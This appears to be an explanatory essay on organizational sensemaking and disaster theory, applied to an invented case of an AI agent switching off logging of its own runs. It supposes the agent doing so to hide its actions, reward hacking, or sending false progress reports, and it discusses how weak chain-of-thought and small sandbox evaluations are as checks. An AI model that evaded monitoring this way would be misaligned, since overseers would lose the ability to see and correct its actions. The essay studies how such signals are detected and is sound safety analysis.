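# How organizations interpret ambiguous signs of danger, and why an AI company may settle early on a harmless explanation

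## Ambiguous signals and the idea of sensemaking

Sensemaking is the process by which people turn puzzling events into a shared account they can act on. Scholars of organizations have studied it since the late 1960s, often by examining what people involved in disasters thought was happening at the time. The idea now also applies to companies that build artificial intelligence, whose engineers sometimes see a system do something nobody asked for and have no simple way to look inside it and find out why.

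In an invented case, employees at an AI company use an agent, meaning an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, to write and test the company's own code. A separate program logs each command the agent runs. An engineer clearing disk space notices that a few logs stop early. She finds that in 3 of the past month's 4,000 runs, the agent issued a command that switched off the logging of its own job. Each time, it then finished the task and delivered working code.

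At least four explanations fit. One is a software bug. The agent may run a standard set-up script with a faulty line that turns logging off under rare conditions, in which case the company only has to repair the script. Another is that the agent was saving time. Logging slows long jobs, so if the developers trained the model by rewarding fast completion, it may have learned to finish sooner by turning logging off. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. The company would then remove the agent's permission to change logging. It would also have to examine the training, since a model that has learned one shortcut may have learned others.

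A misread instruction would also explain the gap in the log. An employee may have written "keep the output quiet", and the agent took this to include the log. The remedy would be to word the instruction more clearly. The last possible explanation is that the agent deliberately switched off the log to hide what it did next. The company would then need to suspend the agent everywhere, reconstruct what it did in the unrecorded minutes, review all the code it had touched, and tell the executives the same day.

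Concealment would be a clear case of misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims or methods its developer would reject. But the developer would also reject a shortcut through the logging system, even if the agent had nothing to hide, so the distinction investigators often draw between misalignment and an honest mistake is not clear-cut. The team is therefore making an interpretation when it calls the time-saving explanation a "quirk" or "misalignment", and much of what happens next depends on that choice.

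### Uncertainty and equivocality

The engineer will probably want to collect more logs first. Whether that helps depends on which of two conditions she faces. *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design* (Daft and Lengel, 1986) distinguishes uncertainty from equivocality, which people often confuse. Uncertainty is a lack of information. The paper illustrates it with the game of twenty questions, in which each yes or no brings the player measurably closer to the answer. Equivocality is the existence of several conflicting interpretations of the same situation. People facing it are unsure which questions to ask, and new data may settle nothing or even add to the confusion.

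The logging case has both. The company is uncertain how often the agent does this, and more runs will reduce that uncertainty. With 3 cases in 4,000 runs, a standard 95 percent interval for the true rate is about 1 in 6,500 to 1 in 460. If the company waits for 40,000 runs and finds 30 cases, the interval narrows to roughly 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 930.

More logs like these would do little to help the engineer work out why the agent does it. Suppose she started out thinking a bug ten times as likely as concealment. Another log that breaks off after the same command is about as probable under either explanation, so it leaves the odds where they were. After thirty such logs, she knows quite well how often it happens, but her odds are still ten to one. To change them, she needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than another. To test the shortcut explanation, she could rerun the three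 jobs on a machine where logging takes no time. To look for a bug, she could read the set-up script line by line. Concealment is also hard to check, because if the agent was hiding something, it did so in the minutes that no log covers.

Two other sources of evidence look promising but have similar limits. Many models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before an action. If one of the three runs contains a line about making the job faster, that somewhat favors the time-saving account. But the written reasoning may not reflect what drove the action, and an agent trying to hide its motives could have produced the same line. The team could also run an evaluation, a test of a model's abilities or conduct. Engineers often run these in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which the model should not be able to reach real systems. But at a rate of 3 in 4,000, an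 evaluation of 500 runs has about a 69 percent chance of producing no cases, and the team would need around 4,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A clean result from a small evaluation is therefore very weak evidence, though it could easily seem reassuring.

Daft and Lengel treated uncertainty and equivocality as independent dimensions, which makes four combinations. A firm with a routine technology and a stable market has little of either, so it can run on standing rules. Rising turnover among clerical staff is uncertain but hardly equivocal, because managers know what to ask and can survey the people who leave. The decision whether to buy another company is equivocal even when few facts are missing, because no data can show beforehand that the purchase will work out. Both are high in the logging case. Daft and Lengel put rapid technological change and technologies that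 are hard to analyze in the same category.

Their account of how managers resolve equivocality needs care here. They argued that managers discuss the matter and together define an answer that data could not supply. That may be the only kind of answer available for a question about a company's goals. But the agent's command had a cause, which doesn't depend on what the meeting agrees. Even a good discussion could therefore end with everyone agreeing on the wrong explanation.

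### How sensemaking differs from decision-making

The American psychologist Karl Weick (1936–2026) gave this field most of its vocabulary. He spent the largest part of his career at the University of Michigan and died on 21 May 2026, as Butcher reported in an obituary for the Academy of Management. His first major book, *The Social Psychology of Organizing*, came out in 1969, and he revised it heavily in 1979. *Sensemaking in Organizations* followed in 1995, and *Managing the Unexpected*, written with Kathleen Sutcliffe, in 2001. Many people outside universities know him for the articles on disasters he wrote between these books, above all the one on the Mann Gulch forest fire of 1949.

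*The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) contrasts sensemaking with decision-making. Someone making a decision starts with a clear question and tries to remove ignorance, while someone making sense of a situation has vague questions and muddy answers, and works toward an agreement that reduces confusion. Until people have some idea of what is going on, Weick wrote, "there is nothing to decide." At the AI company, people can decide whether to suspend the agent only once somebody has described the three runs as something that might warrant suspension. If the first description is "logging failure", they decide which engineer should fix it, and nobody raises the option of suspending the agent.

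The distinction also changes how one looks at failures. *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (Weick, 2020) cites Scott Snook's study of how two American F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. Snook concluded that asking why the pilots decided to fire was the wrong place to start. They had mistaken the helicopters for something else, and Snook thought he might have done the same in their circumstances.

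A cue is a detail that somebody notices, such as a log that stops early, and a frame is the prior idea that gives the detail its meaning. Someone who thinks "our logging software is unreliable" would see the short log as a nuisance, while someone who thinks "capable models may try to escape oversight" would see it as a warning sign. Weick said he chose the awkward word "equivocality" over more familiar ones because it implies openness to more than one meaning, and that for this reason sensemaking is about frames rather than decisions.

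Researchers still disagree about whether sensemaking happens in individual heads or in conversation, and whether it is continuous or starts only when something interrupts the routine. Some have already applied the idea to AI. In *What Did My AI Learn*, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues described data scientists' efforts to understand a model's behavior as a form of sensemaking, and had 10 data scientists think aloud while using a purpose-built tool to choose an image-captioning model. The study helps explain how one person comes to understand a model, but it leaves out the colleagues, managers and release dates that surround an engineer with three strange logs.

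### Enactment, selection and retention

Weick modeled the process loosely on natural selection. *On the way to Ithaka* (Tsoukas, Patriotta and colleagues, 2020), a review written for the fiftieth anniversary of Weick's first book, lays out the model's four elements. The process begins with what Weick called ecological change, when something happens that differs from what people are used to. In the invented case, the change is that three logs end too soon.

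The next step is enactment, in which people respond to the change and, in doing so, single out part of it for attention. The engineer pulls 3 runs out of 4,000, opens a ticket titled "logging failure" and sends it to the infrastructure team. This is reasonable, but the infrastructure team will now treat the runs as a logging problem, when the safety team might have treated them as a conduct problem. Weick used "enactment" to describe how people's own actions help produce the situation they then interpret. In Butcher's *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty* (2026), Sally Maitlis of Oxford gave the example of decisions about testing and travel in the first weeks of Covid-19, which affected both where the virus spread and where anyone could see it. Weick (1988) also argued, in *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, that the actions people take to understand a crisis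 often intensify it.

In selection, people apply interpretations from past experience to whatever seems odd and keep one that explains it reasonably well. The infrastructure team has seen missing logs before, and the cause last time was a bug, so the team concludes that this is a bug too. In retention, people store that interpretation for later use. The team closes the ticket as "known logging bug". When a fourth log stops early, an engineer searches the old tickets, finds the phrase and doesn't investigate further.

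That loop from retention back to enactment is the part of Weick's model that matters most for an AI company. Tsoukas and colleagues pointed out that an organization in this model has direct contact with the outside world only during enactment. If retained beliefs govern what people notice as well as how they interpret it, the organization can cut itself off from that world. Weick's answer was to trust past experience at one step and doubt it at another. He found that wildland firefighters do this. They post lookouts and stay in communication based on what they know about a fire, and they also mark escape routes and safety zones in case they are wrong. The AI company could similarly repair the script as though the cause were a bug, and also add a second log that the agent cannot switch off.

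The model's reliability is open to question. As Tsoukas and colleagues noted, Weick offered natural selection explicitly as a metaphor, readily called parts of his work speculative, and claimed only modest accuracy for theories this general. An observer can use the sequence to decide where to look, but not to estimate how often a team will pick the wrong explanation.

### Seven properties

Weick later listed seven properties of the process in *Sensemaking in Organizations*. The italicized wording is his, and the examples come from the invented case.

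1. Sensemaking is *grounded in identity construction*: people read events in the light of who they take themselves to be, so the author of the set-up script sees a possible bug where a safety researcher sees a possible deception.
2. It is *retrospective*: people understand what happened only after it has happened, so the team reconstructs the three runs at the end of the month, already knowing that the delivered code works.
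3. It is *enactive of sensible environments*: people create part of what they go on to interpret, so if the team blocks the logging command, it gets a month of complete logs that look like proof of a cure.
4. It is *social*: people form their accounts with others and for others, so an engineer who privately finds the runs alarming may write "anomalous" in a ticket that her manager will read.
5. It is *ongoing*: there is no pause in which to think, so the team debates the three runs while the agent finishes more than a hundred new ones every day.
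6. It is *focused on and by extracted cues*: people build a large story from a few details, so an engineer who happens to notice that all three jobs were slow ones will build a story about speed.
7. It is *driven by plausibility rather than accuracy*: people want an account good enough to go on with, so "a bug in the script" may satisfy the team before anyone has found the faulty line.

The last property makes it hard to use Weick to judge a company's conduct. In the 1979 edition of his first book, he argued that interpretations in an equivocal world are reasonable or unreasonable, and that it is nonsense to call them right or wrong. But in his Mann Gulch article, he treats the crew's belief about their fire as an illusion that helped to kill them. In the logging case, interpretations should clearly be judged as right or wrong, because the agent either was or was not hiding something.

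### The question for an AI company

A benign reading is an explanation under which odd behavior needs at most a local fix. The bug and the misread instruction are benign readings, and so is the time-saving explanation if the team treats the shortcut as a one-off. Early closure means dropping the rival explanations before there is enough evidence to tell them apart. Whether a company in this position is likely to adopt a benign reading early is a separate question from whether doing so would be an error.

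Software often fails for mundane reasons, and a company that suspended its AI agent over every oddity would get little work out of it. In her interview with Butcher, Maitlis granted that people in ambiguous situations need plausible accounts to keep acting. But she worried that the first such account also relieves anxiety, and can make leaders less receptive to information that should change their minds. Weick (1995) went further and held that once people have an explanation, they tend to read later contrary information as confirming it. If so, a team that settles early on the wrong explanation may not correct the mistake on its own.

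An organization can be right most of the time and still stop checking too early. Let *p* be the probability, after a first look, that the harmful explanation is true, *H* the loss that further checking would prevent if it is, and *C* the effort of checking, measured in the same units as *H*. Stopping is a mistake when *pH* is greater than *C*. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance of concealment, another week of her work would expose it, and missing it would do the company as much harm as losing a thousand such weeks. Then *pH* is ten weeks and *C* is one, so she should keep looking, even though the harmless explanation is 99 percent likely to be true.

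## Why a first explanation tends to stick: the theory

Given those figures, the engineer with the three short logs should keep looking, even though she is almost certainly dealing with a bug. Scholars of organizations have described several reasons why people in her position stop looking. These are easy to confuse because they all end with a closed ticket, but they call for different remedies. Two competing accounts are that people often see the danger and go ahead anyway, and that it is usually right to stop looking.

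### Plausibility, commitment and capacity

Weick started from the idea that people look for an explanation they can act on and stop when they have one. *Plausibility over Accuracy* (2013), a blog post that reproduces passages from his 1995 book, states this bluntly: "Even if accuracy were important, executives seldom produce it." Weick didn't regard this as much of a problem. He held, drawing on the psychologist Susan Fiske, that people believe what accounts for their experience but also favor what is interesting, emotionally appealing and relevant to their goals. The bug explanation does well by these standards. It fits the short logs, points to a repair that somebody can finish by Friday, and lets the agent keep working. Concealment fits the logs equally well, but it doesn't point to a quick repair or let the agent keep working.

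That accounts for why a team accepts the bug explanation, but not why it would hold on to it. People easily give up a guess when nobody has staked anything on it. In his 1988 paper, Weick used Gerald Salancik's work on commitment to explain why some explanations persist. People are bound by their actions when those actions are public, hard to reverse and freely chosen. They can't deny such an action or blame it on someone else, so they need good reasons for it. These reasons, which Weick called tenacious justifications, are often stronger than the beliefs people form when less is at stake. They direct people's attention and in time become assumptions that nobody thinks to examine. In Weick's example, once someone in a control room has publicly declared a gauge broken, the last thing that person will consider in a crisis is that the gauge works.

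In the logging case, what people do with the ticket may matter more than its wording. Suppose the head of the infrastructure team tells a company meeting that the agent is fine, and two other teams therefore give it access to their code. A fourth short log would now count against her judgment as well as against the script. Weick suggested finding out who is "on record" with irreversible claims about a technology, because those claims will have been scrutinized less than others.

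Weick noted that a firm justification can also help confused people get their bearings and then build a fuller and more accurate picture. And a safety researcher who has publicly called the agent deceptive may defend that view just as stubbornly as someone else defends a harmless explanation. So commitment explains why a first explanation lasts, but not why it would be a harmless one.

Drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, Weick argued that people more readily perceive a threat when they think they can do something about it. Specialists check whether the world needs the few things they do well, and if it doesn't, they see nothing else. The infrastructure team can repair a script in an afternoon, but if it can't find out whether the agent was hiding something and has no authority to suspend the agent, it has little reason to dwell on that possibility.

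### How the response changes the evidence

Enactment means that a team's actions may also change the evidence while the team is still deciding what it means. Weick argued that when people act on the part of a situation they have singled out, they often push it toward what they already believed. For example, an operator who sees an unexpected rise on a temperature gauge might tap the gauge or carry on as before. Enactment occurs only when his response partly shapes what he sees next.

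Weick's main case was the December 1984 leak of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The leak killed thousands of people. Top managers had assumed that the plant was unimportant and gave it few resources. Skilled workers became discouraged and left, maintenance became sloppy, and the operating crew shrank from 12 to 6 people a shift. The plant came to match the managers' assumption. Weick stressed that this assumption was originally about the plant's value, not directly about safety.

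A public commitment made things worse at the plant. Management had announced that it had corrected every safety violation in a report of September 1982, and in Weick's reading it then took safety for granted. It later disconnected the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, as a relatively safe way to save electricity. The company had also kept the dangerous process secret, partly to prevent "unnecessary" alarm. On the night of the leak, the siren did not sound until gas was escaping. It stopped after five minutes and did not sound again until the leak had lasted 90 minutes.

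An AI company would do something similar on a small scale if it blocked the logging command, because that would remove the only symptom that could show whether the trouble was continuing. Suspending the agent would also stop it from producing new evidence. Weick described this as a trade-off between dangerous action that produces understanding and safe inaction that produces confusion.

How strongly Bhopal supports the theory is debatable. Weick relied on newspaper reports and other people's books about the disaster, and he conceded that his emphasis on human action might border on hyperbole. He also wrote that the loop between belief and action can trap people in a first interpretation but seldom does, because preconceptions are usually weak, actions usually novel and memories usually flawed. It is less clear that this holds for a software company. A ticket system keeps every word of an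 old conclusion, and the operators of an agent that runs thousands of similar jobs a month have few occasions to do anything new.

### Normalization of deviance

Weick's mechanisms can take hold within hours of a first guess, but an explanation can also become fixed over years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, using an archive of more than 200,000 documents, and summarized her study in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). She wanted to know why engineers had kept recommending launches even though the booster rockets often came back damaged. She attributed this to the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually redefine an anomaly as acceptable because nothing bad has followed from it.

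When an anomaly turns up, the group at first treats it as a heightened risk. Engineers then analyze it, find a cause specific to that occasion, fix it, and show by tests and calculations that the damage is within tolerable limits. The group declares the risk acceptable and uses that decision as the standard for judging the next anomaly. Because the changes come in small increments, no single step looks reckless. Vaughan thought the engineers would have had a much stronger signal if the changes had come all at once, or if damage from one common cause had appeared on every flight. Instead, uneventful flights came in between, and the engineers interpreted each episode as "separate and local".

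The first explanation stuck partly because nobody had flown such a vehicle before. Everyone expected it to come back with faults, so a fault alone did not surprise them. AI developers are in much the same position with a new model, because they expect some odd behavior from it.

What Vaughan called the culture of production then sustained the belief. NASA's engineers were trying to meet demands for technical rigor, low costs, punctual launches, and obedience to procedure. Concern about the schedule discouraged them from halting flights for the long tests that might have explained the boosters' behavior. They took rigor to mean giving more weight to numbers than to an experienced engineer's unease. Following every rule also reassured them that their assessments were correct. An AI company that requires a formal review of each anomaly could therefore become more confident in its harmless explanations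 without having better grounds for them.

### The incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner had described a related process in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which is excerpted at length in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work. He began with public inquiries into three major disasters and divided the course of such events into stages. At first, people share beliefs about hazards and take precautions based on them. Then comes an incubation period, in which people overlook or misunderstand a growing number of events that contradict these beliefs. A precipitating event exposes the gap in their precautions, and the disaster begins. Rescue follows, and finally people revise their original beliefs.

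Turner gave several reasons why people miss warnings. A conspicuous problem can distract them from a bigger one, and insiders tend to disregard complaints from outsiders. Information can get lost in complicated work, and precautions can be so out of date that nobody notices when people violate them. He added that people are reluctant to fear the worst. *Disaster Incubation*, an essay that revisits his book, presents the idea as an interaction of cognitive and sociological factors, which suggests that more alert employees would be only part of a remedy.

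In a passage that *Barry Turner* reprints, Turner also observed that powerful groups specify the kinds of hazard they recognize. Anyone who sees a different kind may have to dispute the official definition before others will look at the evidence. For example, an AI company's list of dangers may cover cyberattacks and biological weapons but have no category for an agent that switches off its own log.

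Incubation and normalization overlap, and some later writers treat them as versions of one idea. But Turner limited the incubation network to discrepant events that people miss or misperceive. He thought that if the only thing wrong was a poor response to a recognized warning, the result was more likely to be an ordinary accident. NASA's engineers noticed the damage, studied it at length and misjudged it. In the logging case, the simplest form of incubation would be short logs sitting on the disk for a year before anyone looked. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, wrote that when people filter out warnings or fail to recognize them, problems build up and intensify until the organization fails.

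### What leaves the team, and what doesn't

Vaughan uses a separate concept, structural secrecy, to explain why people outside the team might not step in. Division of labor and hierarchy keep relevant knowledge apart, even when nobody is hiding it. Units cannot see most of each other's work, and they use different technical languages. Rules that require reports to be distributed widely can make this worse, because people receive more paper than they have time to read.

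NASA had tried to guard against this with formal reviews, in which outsiders aggressively criticized the engineers' analyses. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and Vaughan pointed out that the reviewers depended on the engineers' briefings and could challenge only what the engineers presented. A safety reviewer at the AI company might similarly receive a list of 200 closed tickets, and she would need some reason to open the one that reads "known logging bug".

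*Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993; first published in 1958) describes a related process called uncertainty absorption, in which people pass a conclusion up a hierarchy without the doubts and evidence behind it. Structural secrecy, by contrast, keeps knowledge inside a unit. The engineer thinks a bug is the most likely cause but has not found the faulty line. Her manager reports that it looks like a logging bug. The next manager lists a logging bug under repair, and the chief executive reads that there are no open safety issues. Nobody has lied, and the people at the top could not have read 4,000 logs themselves.

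Vaughan described something similar at NASA, where engineers had to classify every component as an "Acceptable Risk" before a launch and so routinely turned technical uncertainty into certainty.

The loss matters most to whoever has to combine several reports. Suppose ten teams each find an unrelated oddity, are 90 percent sure it is harmless, and report it as "harmless". If their confidence is well founded and the cases are independent, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one is not harmless. Only the executive has all ten reports, and she cannot work this out because they omit how sure each team was.

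### People who see the danger and go ahead

A simpler explanation than the misunderstandings described so far is that some people recognize the danger but proceed because they would lose too much by stopping. *Sources of technology failure* (2023), an overview of organizational causes of disasters, lists as one cause top managers who are under pressure to keep producing and resist a shutdown that would give others time to sort out anomalies. An AI company has many similar reasons to keep going, such as a release date, a competitor's new model or a falling share price.

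Vaughan discusses the purest form of this view, in which managers are "amoral calculators" who weigh the gains from a violation against the likely penalty. There is evidence for it. In Gilbert Geis's study of price fixing among makers of heavy electrical equipment, executives said they had known it was illegal and harmful. In documents about the Pinto, a car with a dangerous design, Ford compared the cost of a redesign with a monetary value for the lives the redesign would save. Statistical studies have repeatedly found that companies under competitive and economic strain break more rules.

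The argument holds even without a coldhearted executive. An engineer may privately put the chance of concealment at one in five and still write "bug" on the ticket, because her manager has promised the agent to a customer. A researcher who had only the tickets could not distinguish hers from one written by a team that honestly believed in the bug.

Vaughan herself started with this explanation. She told Columbia Magazine (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*) that the official report had made NASA's managers look amoral and calculating. In the archive, she found that the actions investigators had called violations had followed NASA's rules. She also cites Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found evidence in only two that anyone had carefully weighed costs and benefits.

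This is better evidence against the idea that managers knowingly trade safety for money than against the broader claim about interest and pressure. The organizations Grabosky studied were not companies competing for customers. People who trade safety for money have good reason not to write it down, so the lack of a written calculation proves little. People can also follow every rule while knowing that what they are doing is unsafe. Vaughan herself thought production pressure played a critical part in the disaster. She argued that it influenced both engineers and managers before they began to reason, by affecting what seemed sensible to them.

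The disagreement matters in practice because fines and dismissals may deter someone who is weighing costs and benefits, but they will have much less effect on someone who believes that nothing is wrong.

### When closing the case is sensible

According to the other rival account, people do settle on explanations early, but this is not a failing. Most anomalies in a complicated technology are harmless, and checking them takes time. A company that treated every anomaly as an emergency would soon start ignoring its alarms.

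The case studies behind the theories are also a biased sample. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some complex systems are bound to fail. In a later article, which *Barry Turner* quotes, he wrote that accident investigations "examine only systems that failed" and leave out similar systems that did not. Many engineering teams may close cases as readily as NASA's did without ever having a disaster. Someone who starts from the disaster will easily mistake ordinary habits for its cause.

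More checking would not prevent every disaster. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) used the 1988 fuselage failure of an Aloha Airlines jet to argue that some accidents are unavoidable because engineers have to rely on beliefs that may be reasonable and still turn out to be false.

A calculation with invented numbers helps show how far this defense goes. Suppose that before any signal there is a 2 percent chance that the agent is dangerous, and that each signal is three times as likely if the agent is dangerous as if it is harmless. The signals might be a short log, then an attempt to open a file the task did not require, then a false progress report. By Bayes' rule, each signal multiplies the odds of danger by three, as long as the signals are independent once we know whether the agent is dangerous.

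| Signals so far | Odds of danger | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.061 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 0.184 | 15.5% |
| 3 | 0.551 | 36% |
| 4 | 1.653 | 62% |

The company must also decide when to halt the agent. Suppose a needless halt does one unit of harm and a needed halt prevents nine. If *p* is the probability of danger, halting reduces harm on average when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 10 percent.

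After one signal, the company's estimate is below that threshold, so it is right to carry on. A company that pooled the first two signals would go above the threshold and halt. But if the team closed the first case as harmless and judges the second from scratch, it starts again at 2 percent and again arrives at 5.8 percent. The same happens with the third and fourth signals. Each closure looks correct on its own, and the company never reaches the threshold. The result is the same if four teams hold one signal each and never compare them.

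When pooling puts the probability of danger at 15.5 percent, about 85 of every 100 halts will be needless. The halts are still worthwhile because the stakes are nine to one, but employees will mostly see false alarms and may conclude that the policy is bad.

The number of signals needed to justify a halt also depends on the stakes. If a needed halt prevented 20 times as much loss as a needless one caused, the threshold would be just under 5 percent, and the company should stop at the first signal. If the two amounts were equal, the threshold would be 50 percent, and the company should wait for the fourth signal.

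A more serious objection is that the signals may not be independent. If one faulty line in a script produces all of them, the later signals add almost no evidence to the first, and the probability stays near 5.8 percent however many arrive. A company that counted each signal as new evidence would halt its agent over a trivial bug.

Many cases will fall somewhere in between. After the first signal, a second takes the company past 10 percent if it is a little over 1.8 times as likely when there is danger as when there is not. If the second and every later signal are each 1.3 times as likely, the company passes 10 percent at the fourth signal.

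Weeks without a signal also affect the estimate. Suppose a dangerous agent gives a signal in 30 percent of weeks and a harmless one in 10 percent, which keeps the ratio at three. Two signals in two weeks give the 15.5 percent probability of danger in the table. Two signals in ten weeks give only about 2.4 percent, because the eight quiet weeks are evidence that the agent is harmless. That evidence would be weaker if the agent could hide its signals.

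The defense therefore works well for a single weak anomaly and for repeats of an anomaly whose harmless cause the team has found. It works less well for a series of different anomalies that the team has assumed to have the same cause. A ticket labeled "known logging bug" can hide this difference because it looks the same whether or not anyone has found the faulty line of code.

### Telling the accounts apart

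Critics say sensemaking is better at explaining events afterward than at predicting them. Psych Safety's *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking*, a summary of a 2005 paper by Weick and two colleagues, repeats this criticism. The other theories could have the same problem, since an observer can usually find some trace of each in a case that ended badly. But the theories imply that an investigator should find different things in the logging case.

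| Account | What an investigator would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Plausibility (Weick) | The team readily gives up the bug explanation when someone offers another that is equally convenient. |
| Commitment (Weick) | Given the same evidence, people who have publicly vouched for the agent defend the bug explanation longer than people who have not. |
| Enactment (Weick) | Two teams start with the same logs, respond differently, and end up with different evidence. |
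| Normalization of deviance (Vaughan) | An anomaly that caused concern in January is acceptable by June, and the files contain a sincere technical argument for each step. |
| Structural secrecy (Vaughan) | People change their minds when separate units compare what they already know, without any new tests. |
| Incubation (Turner) | The warnings are in the records, but nobody treated them as warnings. |
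| Uncertainty absorption (March and Simon) | Reports become more confident at each level of the hierarchy, although the evidence is the same. |
| Interest or pressure | People express more alarm in private than in their official reports, and close fewer cases when the penalty for a wrong closure rises. |
| Sensible closure | An independent check of randomly chosen closed cases finds danger about as rarely as the team had assumed. |

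Normalization and self-interest are the hardest to tell apart, because production pressure plays a part in both and the official reports may be identical. Private messages would help distinguish them, because engineers who have come to see the anomaly as normal should sound as calm with each other as they do in their reports. To test whether closure was sensible, the company would have to reopen some cases that nobody is worried about, which it could do without waiting for an accident.

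## The Mann Gulch fire

Weick's 1993 article on the Mann Gulch fire is probably the best-known attempt to find these processes in a real event. The fire killed 13 men in Montana on 5 August 1949. Weick argued that the men expected a routine fire for too long, and then could no longer make sense of what was happening. Critics have since checked his account against its sources, which do not support parts of it.

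### The afternoon of 5 August 1949

Mann Gulch is a small valley that runs down to the Missouri River, about 20 miles north of Helena. Lightning had probably set fire to a dead tree there the afternoon before. According to the USDA Forest Service's *mann gulch*, a history of the fire, district ranger Robert Jansson flew over the area at 11:00 a.m. and reported no new fires. A boat operator saw one at 11:55, but his report did not get through until 1:30 p.m.

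Sixteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote places, took off from Missoula at 2:30. One was airsick and stayed on the plane. The other 15 had landed by 4:10, but their radio's parachute failed to open, and the radio smashed on the ground. The men and the spotters on the plane expected a "10:00 fire", one that a crew can have under control by ten o'clock the next morning.

They took until nearly 5:00 to collect their gear. Rothermel (1993), a Forest Service fire scientist, quotes one survivor, Robert Sallee, in his reconstruction, *Mann Gulch Fire*. Sallee told the official inquiry that he had looked at the fire and "decided it wasn't bad." He thought so because it was burning along the top of a ridge, the hours when fires burn hardest were nearly over, and it would have to burn down across a saddle before it could run uphill again.

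The foreman, Wagner Dodge, went ahead to scout and met James Harrison, a fire guard who had been fighting the fire alone for four hours. Dodge worried that the thick forest might be a "death trap". He told his second in command, William Hellman, to lead the crew along the north side of the gulch toward the river, where they could attack the fire from upwind. Dodge and Harrison ate quickly, then caught up with the crew at about 5:40.

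Five minutes later, they found fire between them and the river. The wind in Helena had swung to the south at 3:30 and strengthened to 24 miles an hour, and embers had started new fires near the mouth of the gulch. Dodge turned the crew around and led them back across the steep hillside. At about 5:53, he told them to drop their heavy tools. Two minutes later, with the main fire about 50 yards behind, he stopped, lit the grass in front of him with a match and told the men to come into the burned patch. Someone said, "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here!" and nobody stayed with him.

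Dodge lay face down in the ashes while the main fire passed over him. In a statement reproduced by Wildfire Today, he recalled three gusts of hot air that almost lifted him off the ground. He stood up by 6:10, unburned. Sallee and Walter Rumsey climbed beside the escape fire and squeezed through a crevice in the rock wall below the ridge. The other 13 died, most of them at about 5:56, when the heat stopped Harrison's watch.

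Rothermel estimated how fast the men and the fire were moving at each stage. The fire sped up as it moved from timber into dry grass, where the fuel was lighter and there was more wind.

| Stage | Crew (feet per minute) | Fire (feet per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| From the turn to the dropped tools, 450 yards | 170 | 170–280 |
| From the tools to the escape fire, 240 yards | 360 | 360–610 |
| Beyond the escape fire | about 400 for the slowest men | 600–750 |

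### Weick's explanation

Weick's account starts with the crew expecting a 10:00 fire. He writes that they "rationalized this image until it was too late." The flames on the far slope looked intense, but crew member David Navon was taking pictures of them, and the foreman had stopped to eat. Each man could take the others' calm as evidence that the fire was not serious. The crew grew uneasy, but on Weick's reading their unease did not lead anyone to a different explanation.

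Meanwhile, the crew's organization was weakening. Hellman normally walked at the back, where he repeated orders and checked that everyone had understood them. When Dodge sent him to the front, nobody took over that job. The line stretched out, and Navon tried to lead it. Then Dodge turned everyone away from the river, where they had expected to be safe. Weick believed only Dodge had seen the fire cross the gulch, so the others did not know why they were going back.

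Weick argued that the order to drop tools finished the crew as an organization. A firefighter running from a fire without tools may no longer feel like a firefighter, or like someone who has a foreman. Weick thought this was why the men took Dodge for a madman rather than their leader by the time he lit his escape fire. He drew on Freud's idea that panic is a result of a group falling apart, not the cause, because each member now faces the danger alone. Weick pointed out that Sallee and Rumsey stayed together, and that Dodge kept thinking about his crew.

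Weick called this a cosmology episode, in which people suddenly feel that the world is no longer orderly and also lose the means of restoring order. Roles and shared meaning normally support each other, but he argued that at Mann Gulch the men understood less as their roles weakened, which led them to pay even less attention to those roles. A more resilient crew would have responded to confusion by paying more attention to one another.

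The men held a harmless explanation too long, and later lost all sense of what was happening. The first failure developed over about an hour and a half between landing and the turn, when they collected gear, ate supper and could have talked. The second took about ten minutes, while they hurried uphill. The engineer with the three short logs has a desk, a manager and several days, and she will not forget what her job is, so only the first failure resembles a slow investigation in an office.

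The remedies also conflict. People who are too sure of an explanation need someone to make them doubt it, but people who cannot make sense of what is happening need something to rely on, such as a partner or an order they trust. If an AI company concluded from Mann Gulch that employees should follow their leaders more readily, it could become more likely to settle early on an explanation.

### Four sources of resilience

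Weick named improvisation, the ability to make something new out of familiar materials, as one of four things that might have kept the crew from falling apart. James Fenimore Cooper had described an escape fire in an 1827 novel, but there is no evidence that Dodge knew the book, and most of his experience was in timber, where the method would not have worked. He did know that a fire needs fuel, and he would have known the Forest Service's emergency advice: light a backfire if possible, head for the thin fuel near a ridge, try to work through the fire, and choose where to meet it. Weick thought the escape fire more or less fitted all of this advice. To benefit from it, the other men would have had to understand within seconds what a patch of burned grass was for, which they were unlikely to work out on the hillside without having learned it in training.

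In a virtual role system, each member of a crew keeps everyone's roles in mind, so that he can fill a vacant role or work out what someone else is trying to do. At Mann Gulch, this would have required another man to notice that nobody was repeating orders after Hellman went to the front, and to start repeating them himself. At the escape fire, each man would have had to put himself in Dodge's place and ask why an experienced foreman would light a fire there. Weick noted that the men were relative strangers, which made this a lot to expect of them.

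Weick used "the attitude of wisdom" to mean knowing things without too much confidence or too much caution. Overconfident people are not curious because they think they already know, and overcautious people avoid finding out more because it might leave them less certain. With this attitude, the crew would have treated their belief that this was a 10:00 fire as a guess, and perhaps posted a lookout to watch the mouth of the gulch. Their past success made this difficult. Norman Maclean, whose book on the fire was Weick's source, observed that a crew whose purpose is to put out fires while they are small will not learn much about big ones. Similarly, an AI company that has traced every previous anomaly to a bug will not have learned much about anomalies with other causes.

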